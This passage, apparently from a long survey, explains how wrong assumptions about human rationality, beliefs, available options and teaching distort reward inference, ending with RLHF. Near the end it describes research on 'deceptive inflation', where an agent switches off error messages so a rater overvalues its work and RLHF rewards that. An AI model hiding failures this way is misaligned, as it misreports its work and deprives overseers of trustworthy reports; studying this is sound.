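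The result might be less severe if the machine also estimates β, because it can then infer that the person is erratic and fall back towards its prior, as the "Optimal" model did when Alice finally did her work. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that a robot infers rewards poorly if it wrongly assumes that people give rational demonstrations. A robot with a learned β can anticipate poor demonstrations and ask the person to compare options instead. This reduces the error, but a single noise parameter cannot describe the direction of a bias.

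Extra adjustable parameters may not be enough either. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice and recorded 100 of her drives. They then fitted an IRL model that had the correct rewards for the rest of the task and could adjust the noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The original driver crosses two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crosses the first and avoids the second, and sometimes fails to reach its destination. They looked for a scenario in which IRL would fail, so the example shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

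### A roughly correct model is often good enough

No designer will know exactly how short-sighted or optimistic someone is, so Chan and colleagues tested a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, treating someone with a fixed horizon as having a low discount factor, or the reverse.

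This is encouraging, but outperforming the Boltzmann assumption means little when that assumption can do worse than the prior. Chan and colleagues say that a machine still needs a precise model to benefit from irrationality, rather than just avoid the harm of ignoring it. Their results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a slight error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward, because the proof concerns the worst case, while Chan and colleagues average over a few dozen candidate rewards in small problems.

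Some biases are also harder to measure than others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who were biased towards noticing or ignoring cones, ice and parked cars, and tried to estimate the strength of each bias from their driving. The estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone, but she loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and the drive ends. Even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars therefore has good reason to notice them, so her bias has little effect on how she drives.

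Real people also have many biases at once, including some that nobody has described. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) criticizes models that correct for one bias at a time for this reason, and adds that people often communicate their goals through gestures, which are not attempts to achieve anything directly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most work in this area assumes a person's policy never changes, although people get better at tasks with practice.

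### Evidence from real people

All the experiments by Chan and colleagues, including the driving task, use simulated people. Experimenters cannot choose a real person's biases, and they cannot observe her true reward function to check the inferred one against it. They could ask her what she wants, but they could trust her reply only if they knew how her biases affected it.

Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their algorithm with human judges, who watched an invented diner. In one experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested the diner preferred the café, then rated explanations for a new walk. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the naive diner and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one.

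A second experiment left out the earlier walks and did not tell the judges whether the diner knew which shops were open. Both the judges and the algorithm favoured explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences over those based on temptation. People seem to need some evidence of what a person wants before they attribute her behaviour to a bias.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the diner choose donuts twice and the café once. Of these judges, 54% thought she preferred the café, and Evans and colleagues compared this share with the 59% probability given by the algorithm. They report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which already makes the result consistent with an even split, and a simple calculation for 50 independent answers gives a margin of about 14. The result counts against the view that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, but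 it is weak evidence that they recognize the bias. Human judges could also be wrong about the diner, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

Economists have fitted models of naive and sophisticated discounters to real decisions about mammography, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated nets, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). These studies need extra assumptions about which variables affect what a person gets now, because otherwise several combinations of preferences and discounting may fit the data. A person who locks away her savings gives useful evidence, since she probably expects to be tempted. Like the diner's detour, this evidence comes only from people who foresee their bias, and the paper's method does not readily extend to naive people.

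The most direct recent test is by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model replaces the usual assumption of unlimited planning with a limited horizon that can change from moment to moment, and estimates the value of anything beyond it. They tested it on road layouts and traffic held out of the training data.

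The standard method correctly predicted 54.9% of actions on the road crossing and 62.9% on the highway. The new model raised these figures to 64.7% and 71.8%. A version with one fixed horizon reached 61.0% and 65.4%, so on the highway most of the gain came from letting the horizon vary. A black-box model that imitated the participants did best, with 68.9% and 79.4%.

The inferred horizons may also reflect people's traits. On the highway, participants who rated themselves as more impulsive changed their horizon more when they came close to another car. But the measure of this change varied a lot when Kim and colleagues retrained the model, and the corresponding result for the road crossing was not statistically significant.

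The better model of planning made surprisingly little difference to the inferred rewards. The two methods' rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 on the road crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of the new model had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the human model altered the rewards only slightly more than repeating the training did. Perhaps the wrong assumption about planning distorts inferred goals less in these tasks than in the simulations. Both methods may instead make the same mistake, which can't be ruled out because nobody knows the participants' true reward functions.

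## Wrong assumptions about what people know, what they could have done and whether they are teaching

A machine can infer the wrong goal from watching a person who chooses well. She may be wrong about what her actions lead to, or may have had fewer options than the machine assumes. She may also be acting to teach an observer, when the machine assumes she is simply pursuing her goal. In each case, the machine may correctly model how she chooses but be wrong about her situation.

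### People who are wrong about the world

Suppose a woman chooses between 1 unit for certain and a gamble for an item worth 3 units to her. The gamble pays off 80% of the time, but she thinks it pays off only 25% of the time. She values the gamble at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so she usually takes the certain unit. A machine that assumes she knows the odds solves 0.8 × θ = 0.75 for the item's value θ, and infers that the item is worth about 0.94 to her, less than the certain unit. A wrong discount factor produced the same error in the earlier example of a delayed reward. Skalse and Abate prove a worst-case result for wrong transition probabilities much like the one they prove for discounting.

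*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to infer from people's behaviour what they believe about the world's dynamics, the rules by which actions change it. The paper calls these beliefs a person's internal dynamics. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have steered well for the dry road she thought she was on.

Standard IRL holds the dynamics fixed at their real values and looks for the reward function that makes the person's actions most likely. Reddy and colleagues turn this around. They start with tasks whose reward functions the machine already knows, and look for the dynamics that make her actions most likely. Their human model is the maximum-causal-entropy one, whose soft Q satisfies

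Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)) and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. T is what she expects to happen, which may differ from what does. The machine therefore can't estimate T by recording the results of her actions. Instead, it adjusts T and Q together to raise the probability of the actions she took, with a penalty wherever the first equation fails to hold.

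A single task isn't enough to identify T. If the machine only sees her move toward one target, it can explain everything she does by assuming she expects every action to take her straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and require T to be the same in all of them. They also try limiting T to outcomes that some real action could produce, which amounts to assuming that she confuses one button with another.

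They first tested the method on simulated people in a 7 × 7 grid whose control buttons were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL could not recover the reward function from these people's behaviour until it used the new method's estimate of what they believed the buttons did. An algorithm that tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. The method's success therefore seems to depend heavily on having tasks with known rewards, and a designer may not have any. The method also used 1,000 demonstrations per task from the simulated people to learn their beliefs.

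### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each person played five times without assistance for each of nine flag positions. The algorithm then searched for the version of the game's physics in which this play would have been closest to optimal. It found a version that ran more slowly than the real game. This fits how they played, since they often crashed as though they underestimated gravity.

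The machine then used the inferred physics to help the player. Whenever the player pressed a button, it computed where that action would have taken the craft in the slower game and performed the real action that came closest to that result. This did not require information about where the player was trying to land.

Players landed successfully far more often with this help and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. One would expect this difference from a system that changes what people do to achieve what they were trying to do.

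The study is less convincing as evidence about beliefs. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone, and the study did not compare it with help that only slowed the craft. Someone with slow reactions may also play as if the game were slower than it is, even if she knows its true speed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may also know the real dynamics but use a simpler version because the real ones are too hard to plan with. An assistant that corrects button presses may work whichever explanation is right. But explaining the physics would help a player with a false belief and do little for one who can't plan fast enough.

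Their method learns about beliefs from actions, but beliefs can also distort the answers when people are asked which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. Someone may prefer a clip that ends beside a wall because she expects the robot to pass through it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models that expectation separately, by assuming that a person scores a clip by the reward collected in it plus her own estimate of how good its end point is. In a simulation, two people had the same goal but disagreed about whether a robot could move through walls, and the algorithm recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. This approach relies on people scoring clips that way, and it doesn't by itself help with raters who see only part of what happened.

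### Protecting against a mismatch without identifying it

A machine may have no chance to learn someone's dynamics. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied the case where an expert demonstrates a task in one environment and the machine must do it in another, for example in a car that handles differently from the expert's.

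Ordinary maximum-causal-entropy IRL looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. The robust version makes the same demand under the least favourable dynamics in a set around the machine's own:

max over policies π, min over dynamics M, of the expected sum of −γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ), with the visits of π under M matching the expert's.

To solve this, Viano and colleagues add an imaginary opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control from the player with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The algorithm fits the reward function so that the player and opponent together match the expert's visits to each state, then keeps only the player's policy.

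One of their examples shows why this can help. An agent can move from the starting point to a good state, where it gains 1 unit per step for ever, or to a bad state, where it loses 1 unit per step for ever. The expert always aims for the good state but slips into the bad one 10% of the time, whereas the machine would never slip. A standard learner matches how often the expert visits each state, so it deliberately chooses the bad state 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it loses 1.8 of the 9 units it could have had. If α is 0.9, the robust algorithm attributes all the bad visits to the opponent, so its own policy always chooses the good state and gets all 9 units.

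This result depends on choosing α well. If the opponent is too weak, performance falls off as it does for the standard algorithm, and if the opponent is too strong, the policy becomes slightly too cautious. In tests on small grids, the robust algorithm did better than the standard one when the two environments differed a lot and sometimes slightly worse when they were nearly the same. The main results use whichever of four values of α performed best. A designer would not know that value in advance, but Viano and colleagues suggest setting α from a rough estimate of the mismatch.

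They also prove a limit on how much the standard algorithm can lose:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d measures the mismatch. To get d, add up the differences between the two environments' probabilities for the next state, and take the largest total for any state and action. In the example d is 0.2 and the limit is 18, which is ten times the actual loss and equals the whole gap between always succeeding and always failing. The corresponding limit for the robust algorithm is even higher, so the case for it rests on the example and the experiments.

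Unlike this expert, a person with a false belief acts in the same world as the machine and only plans in a different one, so the proofs do not apply to her directly. An opponent who occasionally takes over is also a better model of accidents than of a steady mistake, such as always underestimating gravity.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A machine that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

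Let C be the choice set, the options the machine believes she was choosing among. The human model is again the Boltzmann rule, with Q replaced by r_θ(c), the value of option c under the reward function θ. The denominator sums over every option in C, so the machine treats each option in C that she did not take as one she turned down.

Suppose a shop sells a large, a medium and a flashy packet of peanuts, and the machine considers two reward functions for the shopper. If she wants value for money, the large packet is worth 2 to her, the medium one 1 and the flashy one 0. If she wants to impress her guests, the large packet is worth 0, the medium one 1 and the flashy one 2. She in fact wants value for money, but she buys the medium packet because the large one is on a shelf she can't see. With β = 1 and equal prior probabilities for the two reward functions, the machine's conclusion depends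 on which packets it assumes she could have chosen.

| Options on the machine's list | Probability that she wants value for money |
|---|---|
| Medium and flashy (her real options) | 73% |
| Large, medium and flashy | 50% |
| Medium only | 50% |
| Large and medium | 27% |

If the machine's list includes all three packets, it learns nothing, because the packet she chose ranks second under either reward function. If the list includes only the large and medium packets, the machine concludes the opposite of the truth, because the medium packet is the worse value of those two, though it was the better value of the two she could see. As with the café she had not noticed, repeated purchases would only make the machine more certain of the wrong answer.

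Freedman and colleagues classify errors of this kind by whether the person had access to the best option on either list, hers or the machine's, and by how the two lists differ. They leave out cases where she does something that isn't on the machine's list, because the machine can then detect that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe behaviour.

They tested each class in four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. The true reward penalises lava and time, and gives a bonus for reaching a goal square. For each class, they drew six random pairs of lists per grid. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on her list, and the machine inferred the reward weights using its own list. Regret is the true reward the machine would have earned after inference with the correct list, minus what it earned with the wrong one. Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

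| Class | Did she have the best option? | Machine's list compared with hers | Mean regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 | Too confident |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she lacked | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 | Too confident |
| B2 | No | Adds options she lacked | 0.228 | Not confident enough |
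| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 | Varies |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most wrong lists did not change the machine's behaviour enough to matter. The high average for B3 comes from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. That average is very uncertain because there were only 24 trials and the results were so uneven, but disasters clearly can happen.

The disasters happen in the same way as in the last row of the peanut table. In one example, the person must choose between two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The machine's list contains this path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other bad path. Her choice is the longest path on the list and has the most lava, so the machine infers that she likes both lava and long journeys. Her choice can be the worst on the list only in B3, because in B2 the list includes everything she could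 have done, including whatever she rejected as worse.

The regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from list X as from list Y. If the machine's regret is 5 when it assumes X and she really had Y, then its regret is −5 when it assumes Y and she really had X. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. Requiring the same choice from both lists is a strong condition, because it means that the difference between them had no effect on what she did.

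Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random lists are not realistic, so they also tried one based on a plausible human habit. People may take the word "goal" to mean the end of the task and consider only paths that stop there. In a fifth grid, the best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal square. The simulated person did not consider that path and demonstrated a long one through lava. The machine assumed she had considered and rejected the better path, and its regret was 0.666.

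### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer should err towards a long list. A long list is more likely to contain everything the person could have done, which makes the disastrous class B3 less likely. But the measured benefit of extra options was tiny in class A2, and in class B2 they did harm.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. They consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the joystick is so hard to use that she spills three quarters of the coffee at best. If the robot compares her demonstration with a list of alternatives that runs from spilling nothing to spilling everything, most of the alternatives spill less, so the robot concludes that she wants to spill coffee. Most IRL methods use such a list because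 they assume that a person can demonstrate anything the robot can physically do.

Their proofs assume a person who always takes her best option, so a reward function is possible only if it makes her choice the best one on the robot's list of her options. Adding options to the list can only rule out more reward functions, and at worst the robot becomes certain of a wrong one. The robot can only rule out fewer if options are removed, so the worst outcome is that it learns nothing. They conclude that underestimating what people can do is safer than overestimating it.

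These proofs seem to conflict with the experiments by Freedman and colleagues, in which extra options usually made the machine less confident, but the two treat human mistakes differently. In the peanut example, a machine that uses the full list with β = 1 treats her choice of the medium packet as a plausible mistake under either reward function and remains undecided. If it assumed that she never makes mistakes, it would rule out both reward functions. It would then become certain of any third candidate that ranked the medium packet first, however unlikely that candidate had seemed before.

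Both pieces of advice address the most harmful kind of list, which includes better options that the person did not have and leaves out worse ones that she rejected. A long list helps by including more of the options she rejected, and a short list can help by leaving out those she didn't have. The guarantee for short lists holds only if every listed option was open to her. The list of large and medium packets is short, but it leads to the wrong answer because she couldn't see the large packet.

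Which way to err therefore depends on what the designer can be sure about. It is often easy to identify worse demonstrations that a person could have given. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot starts with the user's own demonstrations and adds noisier and simpler versions, which she could almost certainly have produced. Her shaky demonstration keeps the cup more upright than these versions do, so the robot infers that she wants the cup upright. Jonnavittula and Losey report that in simulations and a user study, this method recovered people's goals better than the alternatives they tried.

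Waiting for the person to reveal all her options would take too long, because she is trying to demonstrate the task well and so rarely chooses the worse ones. Suppose she can either tilt the cup, which is worth 1, or turn it over completely, which is worth 0, and β is 5. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen her turn it over even once is at most 29%.

### Doing a task and showing someone how

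The person with the joystick knows that the robot is learning from her, which may change what she does. Someone teaching the idea of an even number would give examples like 2, 18 and 202 rather than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets contain only even numbers, but the first rules out more of the wrong ideas a learner might have.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people do the same when they demonstrate a task. In their first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the goal, and others were paid according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals had a clearer route, which led away from the other goals early on. Those showing the task to a partner took this route on an average of 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

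The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task went efficiently to the goal. People who were showing made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain ones, and walked back and forth between two safe colours. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned more accurate rewards from people who were showing than from people who were just doing the task.

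A machine could in principle learn still more if it knew that the person was teaching. A teacher who wanted to show that orange was safe would have stepped on it, so her avoidance of orange suggests that it is dangerous. But this inference depends on the assumption that she is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is safer for the machine to assume that a person is teaching or that she isn't, when it can't tell which is true.

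They define two kinds of person and two kinds of machine. A literal person pursues her goal, with some random error. A literal machine assumes that the person is literal and makes the best use of her behaviour on that assumption. A pedagogic person chooses her actions to inform a literal machine. A pedagogic machine assumes that the person is pedagogic and makes the best use of her behaviour accordingly.

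### Why the literal assumption has the better worst case

Milli and Dragan treat the person and the machine as players in a common-payoff game, in which both receive the same payoff. Write U(person, machine) for this payoff, which could be the accuracy of the machine's inference or the reward it earns afterwards. They prove that

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

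The proof needs only the definitions. The pedagogic machine is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as the literal machine does, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal machine in a way that does not lower the payoff, so the literal machine does at least as well with her as with a literal person. The third holds because the literal machine is the best response to a literal person.

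In their proof, Milli and Dragan assume only that a person's attempt to teach a literal machine works at least as well as not trying. She doesn't have to teach perfectly, but the second inequality can fail if she badly misjudges what the machine will learn from her and teaches it something false.

One of their examples illustrates the ranking. A machine knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. The two possibilities start out equally likely. If grass is forbidden, everyone stays on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses each surface half the time, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. We assume she does so 95% of the time and measure inference by log loss, so a lower number means a higher payoff.

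Now someone walks on the pavement. The literal machine gives a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed. The pedagogic machine gives it only 1/21, because a teacher would almost certainly have used the grass. The average log loss over both possibilities is:

| Person | Pedagogic machine | Literal machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 0.48 |

A machine that watched nobody would have a log loss of 0.69, so the pedagogic machine does worse with a literal person than if it had ignored her. It treats her walk on the pavement as a message when she only wanted to get somewhere. The literal machine makes a milder mistake with a teacher, because it misses part of her message but what it does infer is correct.

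Assuming that people are literal is simpler, but it is false whenever they are teaching. A designer who doesn't know whether people are teaching and wants to limit the damage should still assume they are literal. Whichever assumption a machine makes, its worst case is a literal person, and the best response to a literal person is a machine that assumes she is literal.

The ranking does not show which machine is better on average, because it leaves out how much a pedagogic machine gains with a teacher and how much it loses with a literal person. In the grass example, the pedagogic machine gains 0.13 with a teacher and loses 0.31 with a literal person, so it is the better choice only if more than about 70% of people teach. With other numbers the threshold could be much lower. The ranking also allows ties. If the payoff depended only on whether the machine's best guess was right, the two machines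 would do equally well here, since both guess that the grass is forbidden after seeing someone on the pavement.

### Real people who are trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested both machines on data from the coloured-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 participants. Their model of a teacher adds a bonus to the reward for every step that raises the probability the literal machine assigns to the true reward function. They used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched people's demonstrations. Each machine then had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true.

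As expected from the proof, the pedagogic machine did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal machine did with people who were teaching. With people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic machine no longer had the expected advantage over the literal one, which had been clear with simulated teachers. It did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

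One reason may be that not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed.

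This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic machine would still have been ahead. People must also have departed from the model of teaching in other, unidentified ways, which hurt the pedagogic machine more because it relies on finer details of their behaviour.

Milli and Dragan tested a mixture of the two models, in which a person follows the pedagogic rule for some actions and the literal rule for others. The mixture predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either model alone, but a pedagogic machine that used it did not infer the reward function any more accurately.

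They give a small example of how prediction and inference can come apart. There are two goals and three possible actions, and the machine considers the goals equally likely. The data contain nine observations:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen from people with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen from people with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
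| Model A, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the frequencies exactly and makes the observed actions four times as probable as model B does. But when the machine infers goals from actions, model A gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 1/8 (0.125), while model B gives them 4/27 (0.148). (The paper's figure for model B has a wrong exponent, but the claim holds once it is corrected.) Model B's error about action 3 does no harm, because only people with goal 2 ever take that action. Its error about action 2 helps, because it offsets the machine's mistaken assumption that goals 1 and 2 are equally likely, when goal 2 is twice as common in these data. With the correct prior, model A would infer the goals better. The example shows that fixing one part of a wrong model can make the machine's inferences worse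 if another part is still wrong.

### What the literal assumption gives up

The loss from cautiously assuming that people aren't teaching is easiest to see when teachers follow the pedagogic model exactly. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) used artificial teachers and learners, and scored each learner by multiplying how often it inferred the right goal by how often it reached the goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a literal learner scored 0.15 with a teacher who simply did the task and 0.31 with one who taught. A learner that also allowed for the teaching scored 0.62. So the literal learner benefited from good teaching here, but scored half as much as the learner that allowed for it.

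Teaching quality matters less when the learner has more data. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the literal learner scored 0.76 when the demonstrator was teaching and 0.70 when the demonstrator was not. The literal assumption therefore does the most harm when demonstrations are scarce, which is likely when a busy person has to provide them.

Milli and Dragan suggest instead building machines that are easier for people to teach. A person can choose informative examples only if she can predict what the machine will infer from them, and a simple, literal machine may be easier to predict. If so, better teaching could make up for some of what the machine loses by interpreting her examples literally.

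## Wrong assumptions about the people who rate language models

The people who rate a chatbot's answers know that a machine is learning from them, and the training method treats their choices as literal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The formula that turns choices into scores is a structured human model, so the procedure relies on assumptions about how people behave.

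### The Bradley-Terry rule

The formula is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), a Boltzmann-rational rater picks A with probability

exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry rule, published in 1952. Only the product of β and the difference in reward matters, so developers can fix β at 1 and let the scale of the rewards reflect how reliable the raters are.

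According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most reward models still rely on this rule. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, has no separate reward model but assumes the same rule, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains. DPO replaces r(A) with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing A and the starting model's.

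### Raters who see only part of the work

If the rule is correct and raters see everything a system does, unlimited comparisons reveal which policy is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when raters see only part of what a system does. For example, an agent built on a language model may run many commands that nobody watches, so the rater sees only a log.

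In their human model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and compares the rewards she expects under that belief. The learner still applies the ordinary rule, as if she had seen everything. When what she sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, the learner gives a course of events s the reward

Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), where the sum is over every course of events s′.

Here o is what the rater sees when s happens, B(s′ | o) is the probability she then gives to s′, and G(s′) is the true total reward of s′. The learner therefore rewards work according to how good it looks to her.

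In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 point, and can then try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. Suppose the two are equally likely. The agent can also switch off error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points. If the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

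An open failure gives a total of −4. A hidden failure gives −5, but the rater values the log she sees at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Hiding the failure therefore improves the rating even though it makes the outcome worse.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
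| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. It would select the honest agent only if a rater who saw the short log thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which the rater overvalues its work, counting zero whenever she doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the rater. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive.

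A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and a rater who sees the short log is 90% sure that it hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values the short log at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an agent that tries to install CUDA and openly logs the likely failure, for a true value of −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The rater undervalues this agent's work less than she would undervalue the best policy, but the agent earns less true reward.

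They prove that in this setting, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the truly best policy does not also look best.

The obvious fix is to give the learner information about what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in two small examples, with two settings each. The ordinary learner chose the wrong policy in all four cases, while the learner with this information chose the best policy in three, one of which the researchers attributed to luck.

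The failure occurred in the case shown in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the learner can infer only an average of what the two outcomes are worth. It can give an enormous reward to success with error messages off and still fit every rating. The reward function is therefore not identifiable from the ratings, even though the human model is now correct. In another example, some reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

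The repair also requires knowing the probability that a rater gives to every possible course of events, and real raters don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. They cite a 2017 experiment in which raters watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Given the raters' beliefs, a learner could attribute their approval to grasping.

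No designer can list every feature a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the rater is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model, together with a version of that model adapted to leave out whatever the rater misses. The idea is theoretical, and they call the adapted version its most speculative part. The original model's representations would also have to include things the rater can't recognise, such as whether a difficult proof is correct.

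### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually combines choices from many people as if they all came from one person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she is following.

They prove that with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry rule ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning a comparison. The proof depends on a matching of totals like the one in maximum likelihood IRL. At the best fit, leaving aside a small correction that keeps the rewards finite, each response A satisfies

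Σ P_model(A over B) = Σ P_actual(A over B), where both sums run over every other response B.

Raising A's reward raises every term on the left, so the response that wins most often gets the highest reward. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the data and that the reward model can give any score to any response.

Suppose ten raters compare three responses. Six value the responses one way and four another, and each always picks the response she values more.

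| Response | Value to six raters | Value to four raters | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

Response A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by six votes to four. The reward model still ranks B first, because B always beats C, so RLHF would train the language model to write B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda voting is known to pass over options that beat every rival head-to-head. Checking individual pairs reveals the misfit here, since the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and the actual rate is 40%.

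Raters can also gain by lying. If the six raters pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

A different formula cannot fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater cares. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the few who need it, but the reward model learns only that most raters prefer answers without it.

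Raters can disagree without distorting the learned ranking. If hidden context only adds independent random noise to each response's value, with the same distribution for every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a partial repair that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign of hidden context, and a cautious developer can score each response by the bottom of its range. The researchers used ratings from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which quality each rating judged. They measured how often it preferred a harmful response to a safe one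 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds of rating | 25.1% | 68.2% |
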